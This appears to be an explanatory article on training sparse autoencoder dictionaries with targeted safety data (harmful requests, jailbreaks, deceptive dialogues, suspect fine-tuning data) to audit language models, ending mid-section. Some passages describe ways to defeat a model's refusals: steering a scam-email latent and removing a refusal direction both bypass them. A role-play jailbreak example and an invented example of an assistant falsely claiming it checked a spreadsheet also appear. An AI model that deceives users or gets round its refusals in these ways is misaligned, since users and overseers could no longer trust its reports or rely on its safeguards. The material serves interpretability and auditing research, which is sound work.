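# Sparse dictionaries trained on safety-relevant data for auditing language models

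## Sparse dictionaries, audits and the data a dictionary is trained on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small neural network that reconstructs a language model's internal activity using only a few of its many units at a time. Researchers call these units latents and hope that each one responds to a single concept. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic searched the 34 million latents in its largest dictionary for the model Claude 3 Sonnet and found few that were specific to bioweapons, as its *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported. The team responded by adding synthetic text about bioweapons to the dictionary's training data.

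*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) does show a latent for the development of biological weapons, in a 34-million-latent dictionary of the same model. But a handful of latents reveals little about how a model handles dangerous questions across a whole field, and other groups have since trained dictionaries on harmful requests, jailbreaks and suspect data for similar reasons. In all of this work, it is unclear whether the added text brings out concepts that the model has and the dictionary missed, or whether the new latents only reflect the text that investigators added.

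### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers called the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which passes from the first layer to the last. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because working with it takes less computation than working with activations inside the layers, and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

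Interpreting a model's activations one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, meaning its own combination of neurons. These directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at a time.

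Neurons can also mix concepts without any superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and text comes in four equally common kinds, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

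A dictionary therefore looks for directions instead of neurons. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes an activation value for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $c_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU sets negative results to zero, so that a latent is either silent or positive. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ as a weighted sum, in which each latent contributes its own direction $d_i$ in proportion to its activation value:

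$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert \Big]$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each latent's activation and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the dictionary could reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to match, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some dictionaries have no penalty and instead keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token. The dictionary used in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, has about 2.1 million latents and keeps 64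 activations per token.

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the text that researchers choose to train the dictionary on, so changing the text changes which latents best reduce the loss.

Two numbers describe how well the compromise has gone. L0 is the average number of latents that are active on a token. Explained variance is the fraction of the variation in the original activations that the reconstruction preserves:

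$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. It is easier to compare across models than the raw squared error, which, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes, varies with layer and model size because later layers tend to have larger activations. For the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, L0 was below 300 and explained variance at least 65%. The headline size of the largest needs a correction, though. About 65% of its latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

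A dictionary can score well on both explained variance and L0 without being useful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested over 200 dictionaries and found that gains on these measures did not reliably carry over to practical tasks. It also gives the extreme case of a dictionary with unlimited width, which could keep a separate latent for every activation vector and reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, yet explain nothing. Explained variance can also hide gaps that matter to an auditor. Because it is an average, a missing bioweapons latent would hardly change it on ordinary text.

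### How a latent gets its meaning

Training does not label the latents. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the dictionary and collect the passages that activate it most strongly, called its top activating examples. For one latent in the 34-million-latent dictionary, essentially all of these were references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Other landmarks also activated it, but more weakly.

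Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so a language model usually writes the labels. In the procedure that Karvonen and colleagues adopt, the labelling model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a short description. It then uses that description to predict which passages in a new set activate the latent and which are random. Its accuracy is the latent's interpretability score.

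A label of this kind can correctly describe the text on which a latent fires, even though the latent misses other text that fits the label. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Yet in several places the latent failed to fire on the common prefix "al-", because a second latent covered those cases. So if a latent labelled "deception" never fires during a conversation, an auditor cannot conclude that the conversation is honest.

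Labels and examples connect a latent with text, but not with anything the model does. Bricken and colleagues point out that latents could in principle reflect structure in the dictionary's training data that plays no part in the model's workings. This is a concern for any dictionary, and a greater one when researchers choose the data by topic. The standard check is steering, in which the researcher runs the model on a prompt, sets the latent's activation to a chosen value, and lets the later layers run on the altered activations. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Setting a scam-email latent to the same multiple made the model write a scam email it had previously refused to write.

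This is good evidence because the dictionary's loss contains no information about the model's later output, so nothing in training forces the label and the effect to agree. But ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, and a direction that changes the output at that strength may matter little in everyday use. Templeton and colleagues similarly caution that, although forcing on latents for hatred and slurs produced hateful text, the model would not necessarily produce such text unprompted.

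### What an auditor wants that a probe cannot give

In an audit, investigators look for undesirable behaviours, goals or knowledge in a model, including ones not listed in advance. For those that are listed, they can use a simpler tool than a sparse dictionary: a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the model's raw activations. To detect lying, for example, an investigator might collect five hundred honest answers and five hundred lies, then fit the direction in the activations that best separates the two sets.

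Probes are hard to beat at this job. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) review the comparisons in *Position*. Across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, classifiers that used a dictionary's latents did no better than those that used the raw activations. In a second evaluation, with 500 concepts, four simple baselines outperformed the dictionary. Part of the reason is that a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activations it comes from.

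Peng and colleagues think that these results don't undermine the main use of dictionaries. An investigator has to choose a concept before building a probe for it, whereas a dictionary produces a list of concepts that can be searched for something unexpected. For example, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it answered that it had, although it cannot do this. Just before the answer, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active, and turning it up made the model reveal the word and admit that it could not forget. Few people would have thought to build a probe for dilemmas to catch that lie.

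A probe tests the hypothesis its maker chose, which may be slightly wrong. This happened in a dispute over Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked inside it for "black piece here" and "white piece here", but the model actually represented pieces as "current player's piece" and "opponent's piece".

Unreliable latents also do less damage when they are used only to suggest concepts. Peng and colleagues argue that once a latent has suggested a concept, the investigator can label data for it and test the idea without the latent. They concede that anyone who thinks the important problems all involve known concepts will see little reason here for more work on dictionaries. That concession seems to matter little for audits, because an auditor should probably use probes for known dangers, and the case for a dictionary rests on the dangers the auditor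 hasn't listed.

Targeted data complicates this case. A general dictionary learns from broad web text or ordinary chat, whose topics nobody picks with the audit in mind. A targeted dictionary learns at least partly from data that researchers chose because it contains safety-relevant concepts. This makes it more like a probe, because the investigator has chosen the topic. But the investigator still supplies no labels and doesn't decide how the dictionary divides up the material, so it can still reveal something unexpected within that topic.

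Suppose an auditor suspects that a model has an unusual interest in forged concert tickets, adds 50,000 passages about forged tickets to the dictionary's training data, and finds twenty latents about them. The auditor would almost certainly find such latents even if the suspicion were wrong, because any capable model can represent ticket forgery. It would be more informative if one of the twenty fired while the model was answering a question about train timetables.

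Even without targeting, the contents of a dictionary depend heavily on its training data. Ghosh and Mathai (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on budgets from 5 million tokens up to a reference of 500 million. Reconstruction often came close to the reference with far less data, but the latents took more data to stabilize. For one type of dictionary on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference dictionary rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. A missing latent may therefore reflect the model or only the dictionary's training run.

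### Three datasets

Three bodies of text play a part in any such study, and it is easy to credit one with the effects of another.

The model's own training data determines which concepts it has. Training a dictionary on new text cannot give the model a concept it never learned, though the dictionary may well learn the style or format of that text.

The dictionary's training data determines which of the model's concepts get latents. This data can closely resemble the model's own training data. Templeton and colleagues used text much like Claude 3 Sonnet's pretraining data, with no user-assistant chats, and they say this similarity makes it hard to tell which dataset determines whether a concept gets a latent. The two datasets can also differ by design. The GPT-4o dictionary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* was trained on pretraining documents run through the base model,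 and the researchers then applied it to chat conversations with further-trained versions of the model. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes training a dictionary for the small chat model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a more targeted set of 67,109 harmful and 67,109 harmless prompts.

The inspection data is the text people read to work out what a latent means, and it can mislead badly by itself. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For one neuron, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about dated events, and those from novels were about characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set seemed to give the neuron a clear meaning. Across four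 datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, and directions chosen at random looked meaningful about as often as neurons did. A dictionary's latents should be cleaner than neurons, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) still cites the illusion as a reason for stricter tests of labels.

If latents are inspected only on jailbreak prompts, one that fires on any request to play a character will look like a jailbreak latent. The Llama study used 11,000 prompts, separate from its training set, to choose 75 of its 12,288 latents, and its researchers re-examined by hand any latent that turned out to matter. A separate set guards against latents that merely fit the training prompts, but less well against latents that track a trait found alongside harm in both sets, such as bluntness. Both sets have the same division into harmful and harmless prompts, so the trait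 can accompany harm in each.

### Four kinds of targeted data

Researchers have drawn on four main kinds of material. The illustrations here are invented.

- Harmful requests ask outright for something that the model ought to refuse. A pupil asks how to make a stink bomb that will empty the school hall.
- Jailbreak attempts disguise such a request to get round the refusal. The pupil asks the model to play a retired caretaker who fondly recalls, step by step, the stink bombs of his youth.
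- Deceptive dialogues contain a speaker, often the assistant, who tries to make somebody believe something false. An assistant that never opened a spreadsheet assures its user that it has checked every row.
- Suspect fine-tuning data is material for a model's further training that may instil an unwanted behaviour. A customer submits a thousand cooking questions with answers, and every answer about soup happens to recommend the same brand of ladle.

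In the ladle case, unlike the others, the investigator chooses the data by its source and need not know about the ladles, so the dictionary can still help an audit find something the investigator did not select for. But if the model has already been trained on the customer's data, the same text has trained both the model and the dictionary. A ladle latent alone then cannot show whether the model learned to recommend ladles or the dictionary only learned that the file is full of them.

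## Why rare safety concepts get no latent, and what added data changes

A dictionary has far fewer latents than a large model has concepts, so many concepts get no latent. Training favours the latents that lower the average loss most. A latent lowers it more if the model represents its concept strongly and if the concept comes up often. A short calculation shows how strength and frequency combine, and why adding text on a topic should help.

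### What a latent is worth

Suppose the model represents bioweapons as a single direction in activation space, at right angles to the directions of all its other concepts. The concept is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, where it adds a vector of length $a$ along that direction, and absent on the rest.

Without a latent for bioweapons, the reconstruction misses this vector completely, and the squared error on each such token is $a^2$. With a dedicated latent, whose direction has length one and whose activation is $f$, the token costs

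$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

This sum of error and sparsity penalty is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent's activation is lower than the concept's true strength by $\lambda/2$. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives this result. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call the same bias shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They address it with a dictionary that chooses directions separately from estimating their strengths.

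At its best activation the latent costs $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$ per occurrence, against $a^2$ without it. The difference is $(a - \lambda/2)^2$, and averaging over all tokens gives the gain:

$$G = p\,\Big(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2 \qquad \text{for } a > \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best activation is zero and the latent is worth nothing, however common the concept.

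In the default settings that Anthropic published in April 2024, λ is 5 and the activations are scaled so that their average length is the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 64 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. With these settings, a latent reduces the loss only if its concept has a strength above 2.5. The reduction per occurrence is 6.25 at strength 5 and 56.25 at strength 10. Strength matters a great deal, but concepts differ in frequency by factors of millions and probably much less in strength, so low frequency is usually the reason a rare concept gets no latent.

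Now rank all concepts by their gain. A dictionary with $N$ latents does best by giving one to each of the top $N$, and the gain of the last concept on that list is the threshold the others fail to reach. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, set this up as an allocation problem. If concept $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and loss $L_i(n_i)$ when it has $n_i$ latents, the dictionary must choose the $n_i$ to minimise

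$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

In their simplest case, all concepts have strength 1, and a single latent lowers a concept's loss from 1 to λ, for a gain of $p(1-\lambda)$. (The formula above gives a slightly larger gain because it allows the latent's activation to be below the concept's strength, which reduces the penalty.) The latents then represent the $N$ most frequent concepts, and a wider dictionary adds concepts in descending order of frequency.

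### Where the formula fails

Concept directions are not really at right angles to each other. Suppose the dictionary already has a general weapons latent whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the bioweapons direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. With $a = 10$ and λ = 5, adding a dedicated bioweapons latent reduces the loss by 26 per occurrence instead of 56, because the weapons latent already reconstructs much of the vector. A rare concept this similar to a common one must therefore occur about twice as often to get its own latent as it would without the overlap.

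Several latents can also cover a concept jointly. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. The reconstruction can therefore preserve a concept that has no latent of its own, but nobody will find that concept by reading labels one at a time.

Concepts also tend to appear together, which the formula ignores. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* trained dictionaries on artificial data with controlled rates of co-occurrence. When concepts co-occurred, the latent for the main one sometimes failed to fire on inputs containing that concept. This could happen even when the concepts did not always appear together, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. A latent for harmful requests could similarly fail to fire on requests about poisons because a poison latent covers them.

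A further assumption is that one latent is enough for each concept. Some concepts may occupy a curved region with several dimensions, such as a circle, and Michaud and colleagues show that a dictionary can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more latents. If the benefit of these extra latents falls more slowly than frequency falls from common concepts to rare ones, common curved concepts take most of the latents and crowd out the rare concepts. In one simulation, a single curved concept caused a dictionary of 100 million latents to represent only 3 million concepts. Nobody knows whether real models are like this. When the toy concepts also varied in strength, extra latents stopped helping early, which would make the problem much smaller.

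The formula also describes the lowest possible loss, which training may never reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 dictionaries on artificial data with known concepts, and none recovered all of them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet the learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the true ones, and about ten times too many latents were active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that full recovery is optimal under certain conditions. The main condition is extreme sparsity, where two concepts are almost never present at the same time, but ordinary text contains many at once.

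The formula implies that every latent understates its concept by the same amount, whatever the concept's frequency. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* tested this directly on Pythia-70m, a small research model, by measuring how much each latent's output had to be scaled up to repair the reconstruction. The scaling correlated at 0.79 with the logarithm of the latent's frequency, which the formula does not predict.

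The formula is therefore best used to rank concepts by how likely they are to go without a latent. It is less reliable for predicting what the latents that do form look like. Dictionaries that keep only the $k$ largest activations have no λ, but the ranking is much the same, because the gain is roughly $p\,a^2$ as long as the concept is among the $k$ strongest on its tokens.

### How rare is too rare

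Templeton and colleagues tested how often a concept must appear before Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries have a latent for it. They gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model then wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept.

The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, so the dictionary was missing concepts the model knew. The team then looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the dictionary's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones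 did not.

In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. The calculation in the table uses the published shares of latents that never fired.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never fired | Latents in use | One divided by latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
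| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

After Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of latents in use, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They speculate that this is related to Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common item is about a thousandth as frequent as the most common. If concepts follow this law and latents go to the most frequent ones, the frequency at which a concept gets a latent should fall in inverse proportion to the number of latents.

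The finding supports the ranking by frequency, but it covers only concepts that a single unambiguous word can name. "Deceiving a user about whether a file was opened" has no such word, so a text search can't count how often it occurs. Because the dictionary's training data resembled the model's own, the finding also has two possible explanations. Rare concepts may lack latents because they seldom appear in the dictionary's training data (low $p$), or because the model learned them poorly (low $a$). In the second case, training the dictionary on more text would help much less.

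A wider dictionary could capture the missing concepts, but training it would take far more computation. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion latents in use, roughly 80 times as many as their largest had. If learning each concept takes a fixed number of examples, the training data must also grow about 80-fold. Computation grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would rise nearly 7,000-fold.

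Not all of the added latents would represent new concepts, either. Between the second and third dictionaries in the table, the nominal size grew eightfold, but the number of latents in use grew only about fourfold. Some of the new latents split up old concepts. San Francisco, for example, had one latent in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Anthropic has said that fully covering even one layer might take more computing power than training the language model. An auditor who cares about bioweapons would spend this computing power mostly on latents about other things.

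### Changing the mix

Adding targeted data raises $p$ for the chosen topic and leaves the dictionary's size alone. Let $s$ be the share of training tokens that come from the targeted data, and let $q$ be the concept's frequency within that data. In the mixture, the concept's frequency is

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,q$$

Take a concept that appears once in ten million tokens of ordinary text, so that $p = 10^{-7}$, and once in a hundred tokens of the targeted data, so that $q = 10^{-2}$. A share of 1% gives

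$$p' = 0.99 \times 10^{-7} + 0.01 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-4}$$

The concept is now about a thousand times more frequent. In a dictionary with a million latents in use, its old frequency was a tenth of the level that gives an even chance of getting a latent, and its new frequency is a hundred times that level. A general concept that never occurs in the targeted data becomes only 1% less frequent.

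With a share of 90%, the targeted concept rises to about $9 \times 10^{-3}$, which is 90 times as much as before but hardly useful, since it was already far above the threshold. General concepts meanwhile become ten times rarer. This does not remove their latents by itself, because they all become rarer together and keep their order. They lose latents when concepts from the targeted data overtake them. At equal strength, a concept found only in the targeted data overtakes one found only in ordinary text when

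$$\frac{q}{p} > \frac{1-s}{s}$$

where $q$ belongs to the targeted concept and $p$ to the general one. At a share of 1% the right-hand side is 99, so only the prominent concepts in the targeted data win. At 90% it is 1/9, and a passing detail of the targeted data can beat a general concept nine times as common in its own text.

General concepts can also disappear from the dictionary because its training data contains too few examples of them. A concept that occurs once per million tokens of ordinary text appears 800 times in a run of 800 million tokens if the run is all ordinary text, but only 80 times if ordinary text makes up a tenth of it.

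This suggests that a small share of added text is enough, provided that the text makes the model represent the concept. If a thousand generated passages about pathogens all read like a school textbook, the model may represent "textbook" strongly on every token and "pathogen" only occasionally.

### Recipes

**Training from scratch on targeted data** means setting $s$ to 100%. Concepts then compete for latents according to their frequency in the targeted data, so punctuation and polite phrases keep their latents and most London boroughs lose theirs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did a milder version, using general chat data for a Gemma chat model. The company's existing dictionaries for its chat models had been trained on web text formatted as user prompts, not on the models' own replies. Training from scratch requires a full training run and, above all, a lot of text.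 Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, used 800 million tokens to train a dictionary from scratch, and few safety topics have that much text about them.

**Oversampling** keeps most of the data as ordinary text but gives the topic a larger share than it naturally has. Anthropic did this with synthetic text about bioweapons, reasoning that it could direct more of the limited number of latents to safety. This method also needs a full training run, and somebody has to choose the topic before the run starts. The amount of text is manageable, though. Anthropic's suggested default of 200,000 steps with 4,096 tokens each comes to about 820 million tokens, so a 1% share for the topic would be about 8 million. A collection of 10,000 prompts with 40 tokens each would still have to be repeated about twenty times to fill that share.

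Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, began with a sample of only 9,200 tokens from physics papers. Training on the sample several times improved the dictionary on similar papers but made it worse on physics questions in another format. They preferred to use the sample as a search query to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a large web collection. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially on text in the other format.

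**Fine-tuning** continues training a finished general dictionary on the new data. During this phase $s$ is close to 100%, but the run is short and the latents start as the general training left them. Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned a dictionary on 5 million tokens and got reconstruction about as good as from their 800-million-token run. Fine-tuning used 160 times fewer tokens but only about 10 times fewer updates, because the batches were smaller.

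That fine-tuning adapted the dictionary to a chat version of the model, using the same kind of general text as before. The result shows that a dictionary can adjust to a changed model with little compute, but not that it will learn a rare topic. Kissane and colleagues also didn't check whether the fine-tuned latents were as easy to interpret.

Muhamed and colleagues add a variation that changes the weight of examples without changing the data. In place of the average loss over $n$ examples, they minimise

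$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e^{\,t L_j}\Big)$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on example $j$. For large positive $t$, the examples with the worst loss dominate. An example whose loss exceeds another's by $4.6/t$ counts a hundred times as much in the update, as though it were a hundred times as frequent. This helps rare concepts inside the targeted data, which would otherwise lose out to the common ones. The drawback is that garbled text also has a high loss, so some latents may go to that.

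**Re-initialising some latents** is an optional step before fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues suspected that every latent in a finished dictionary is already in use. In terms of the formula, such a latent must give up its present gain to represent a new concept, and the loss may get worse on the way, whereas a blank latent has no gain to give up. They therefore reset a random portion of the latents before fine-tuning. This erases whatever those latents had learned, and the short run may not train their replacements well. Resetting the latents that never fire seems better.

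Resetting inactive latents can help with rare concepts even without targeted data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used artificial data with 16,384 known concepts. Changes to how standard dictionaries were trained, including resets for some designs, improved recovery even among the rarest concepts. The changes were applied together, so it's unclear how much the resets contributed.

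**Training a small extra dictionary** leaves the general one untouched. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, proceed as follows:

1. Run text from the chosen field through the model and the general dictionary, and record the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ on each token.
2. Train a second dictionary, with 1,024 latents and about 5 active per token, to reconstruct $e$ instead of $x$.
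3. Add the two reconstructions together when using them.

The new latents compete only with one another, so they can't displace the latents for general concepts. In the formula, $p$ becomes $q$, and $a$ becomes the part of the concept that the general dictionary fails to reconstruct. The second dictionary's decoder has no constant term, so it contributes nothing when none of its latents fires. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which chains dictionaries in the same way, notes that the dictionaries must also run one after another when they are used.

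Koriagin and colleagues compared this recipe with others on a model called Qwen-2.5-7B, using a billion tokens for each field. These are their explained variances for United Nations debates:

| Method | General text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| General dictionary only | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Fine-tuning all latents | 0.515 | 0.850 |
| Extra dictionary trained on errors | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| 1,024 new latents trained inside the old dictionary | 0.716 | 0.774 |

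Fine-tuning did far better than the other methods on the debates but far worse on everything else. The extra dictionary did only slightly better than adding new latents, which used 64 active latents per token on the debates instead of 61. A billion tokens of text on a safety topic would be hard to collect.

The errors may also contain parts of concepts that already have latents. If the general dictionary has a $\lambda$ penalty, every active latent understates its concept by $\lambda/2$, and this remainder is part of $e$. The second dictionary can then lower its loss by reconstructing the remainders of common concepts. So before concluding that a new latent represents a missing concept, an investigator should compare its direction with those in the general dictionary.

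### Side effects to expect

The calculation that predicts new latents also predicts some unwanted ones. Suppose a model represents a polite refusal as two concepts at right angles, refusal and politeness, each with strength 10. With λ = 5, a dictionary with a separate latent for each has a loss of 87.5 per occurrence. A single latent for the combination, which has length 14.1, reduces the loss to 64.5. In ordinary text, polite refusals are too rare for this reduction of 23 to matter. In a dataset full of them, the combination gets its own latent, and so may apologetic refusals, brisk refusals and refusals that recommend a doctor.

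This is feature splitting, and it should be worst when the data is very narrow. Kissane has guessed that a dictionary trained only on refusals could split inconveniently far, because at the same width it would have few concepts to learn and could use the spare latents for niche combinations. A little splitting is useful, since an auditor would rather have separate latents for growing a pathogen and spreading it than one latent for biology. But with too much splitting, no latent covers refusal as a whole, and an auditor who monitors only one of the fragments will miss most refusals. Using a dictionary with fewer latents should reduce the splitting.

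If two concepts always occur together in the targeted data, the dictionary may never separate them. For example, if every harmful request in the set came from a retired caretaker reminiscing about stink bombs, the dictionary could represent those requests more sparsely with a single latent for the combination than with one for harm and one for caretakers. That combined latent might not fire properly on a harmful request from anybody else.

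Added data is also likely to displace general concepts, and the drop from 0.719 to 0.515 under fine-tuning shows how large this effect can be. The damage is probably uneven. In a standard dictionary, a latent that never fires on the new data receives no updates, because neither the error nor the penalty depends on its parameters. Latents that fire on both general and new text are most at risk, and these may include the broad concepts an auditor relies on for comparison. Fine-tuning also raised the number of active latents on general text from 50 to 81, so the dictionary became less selective there as well as less accurate.

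The dictionary can also learn latents for the dataset's format or style. Suppose one language model wrote all of the targeted text in a style recognisable on every token, so that the style has $q = 1$. If the concept of interest has $q = 10^{-2}$, a latent for the style is worth a hundred times as much at equal strength, and the dictionary should learn it first.

Such a latent is easy to mistake for a safety latent if the harmless text looks different from the harmful text. Smith and colleagues found an example when they compared harmful prompts from one collection with harmless prompts from another. Only the harmless collection contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. Prompts ending in brackets also distinguished the collections, so the team made the formatting consistent before continuing. For a targeted dictionary, the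 equivalent precaution is to add harmless text from the same source and in the same style. The dictionary will still learn latents for the style, but they will fire on both harmful and harmless text, which makes them easier to recognise as style latents.

### When the concept is not there

No training recipe can recover a concept that is absent from the activations. Here $a = 0$ in the formula, so raising $p$ only multiplies zero. Raising $p$ also makes no difference for any concept weaker than $\lambda/2$, although a smaller $\lambda$ or another design might help in that case.

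A concept may be missing from a dictionary because the model never learned it or because the dictionary was trained on the wrong layer. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries were trained only on activations from the middle of the model. If the model computed a decision to deceive someone only in its last few layers, no number of deceptive dialogues in the training data would give these dictionaries a latent for that decision.

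The dictionary will still learn something from the added text, which makes this failure hard to notice. Suppose a dictionary is trained on 50,000 synthetic passages about an invented poison called vantrel. The model contains no information about vantrel, but it represents poisons and unfamiliar names, and in these passages the two always occur together. The dictionary may well learn a latent that fires whenever vantrel comes up, and a labelling model would label it "vantrel". An auditor could not conclude from that latent that the model contained any information about vantrel before processing the passages.

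## Comparisons of dictionaries trained with and without targeted data

The most direct way to measure the effect of added data is to train two dictionaries on the same model with different text, then look for the same concept in both. Researchers did this in 2024 for bioweapons and refusal. Both times the more relevant text produced better latents, but that text also differed from ordinary web text in other ways besides its dangerous content.

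### Anthropic's bioweapons data

Before Anthropic added synthetic text to the training data, the most relevant biology latents it found were about resources for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and recreational drugs, which was broader than the team had hoped. After the addition, the most important latent for predicting harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to text about dispersing viral particles.

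These latents are clearly closer to the topic. Anthropic concluded that oversampling can guide a dictionary towards safety-relevant concepts, which would partly solve the problem of coverage.

Anthropic asked readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, and the evidence is thin. It did not report how many bioweapons latents it found before and after it added the synthetic data, so the two it described could be most of the gain or a small part of it. It also did not compare latents for a dangerous topic outside the synthetic data, such as counterfeit money, which would have shown how much latents change without new text on their topic. Some would have changed anyway, because dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different latents, according to research cited in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025).

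Anthropic didn't report what the dictionary lost. It also didn't give the share of synthetic text in the training mix, so readers can't use the formula for displaced concepts to estimate the loss.

The team judged the new latents by how well they predicted harmful biology prompts, so a latent that had partly learned the wording of the synthetic text would also have scored well if the prompts shared that wording. The few snippets that Anthropic quoted are about what pathogens can do, which is weak evidence against this possibility. The classifiers that Anthropic later built on dictionaries of this kind allow a firmer test.

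### The refusal direction

Researchers can test how well a dictionary captures refusal by comparing it with a known refusal direction. Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. Removing the direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

To compute this refusal direction, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model, record the activation vector at the last token before the reply, and subtract one average from the other:

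$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

No dictionary is involved so far. To see how well a dictionary represents refusal, they replace every activation vector with its reconstruction and subtract again. The decoder's constant term cancels, which leaves

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \big(\bar{f}_{i,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_{i,\text{harmless}}\big)\, d_i$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is the average activation of latent $i$ on each set of requests. A latent therefore contributes to the direction in proportion to how much more it fires on harmful requests than on harmless ones. A dictionary with a clean refusal latent should need little else to rebuild $r$. A dictionary without one has to assemble $r$ from many latents.

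### Web text against chat

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues applied this test to Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a chat model with about half a billion parameters. They trained two dictionaries on its middle layer with identical settings, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training text. They trained the web dictionary on the Pile, a large collection of web pages and other documents, and the chat dictionary on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They put both kinds of text into the model's chat template, which surrounds every message with special marker tokens, so a web document looked like a message from a user.

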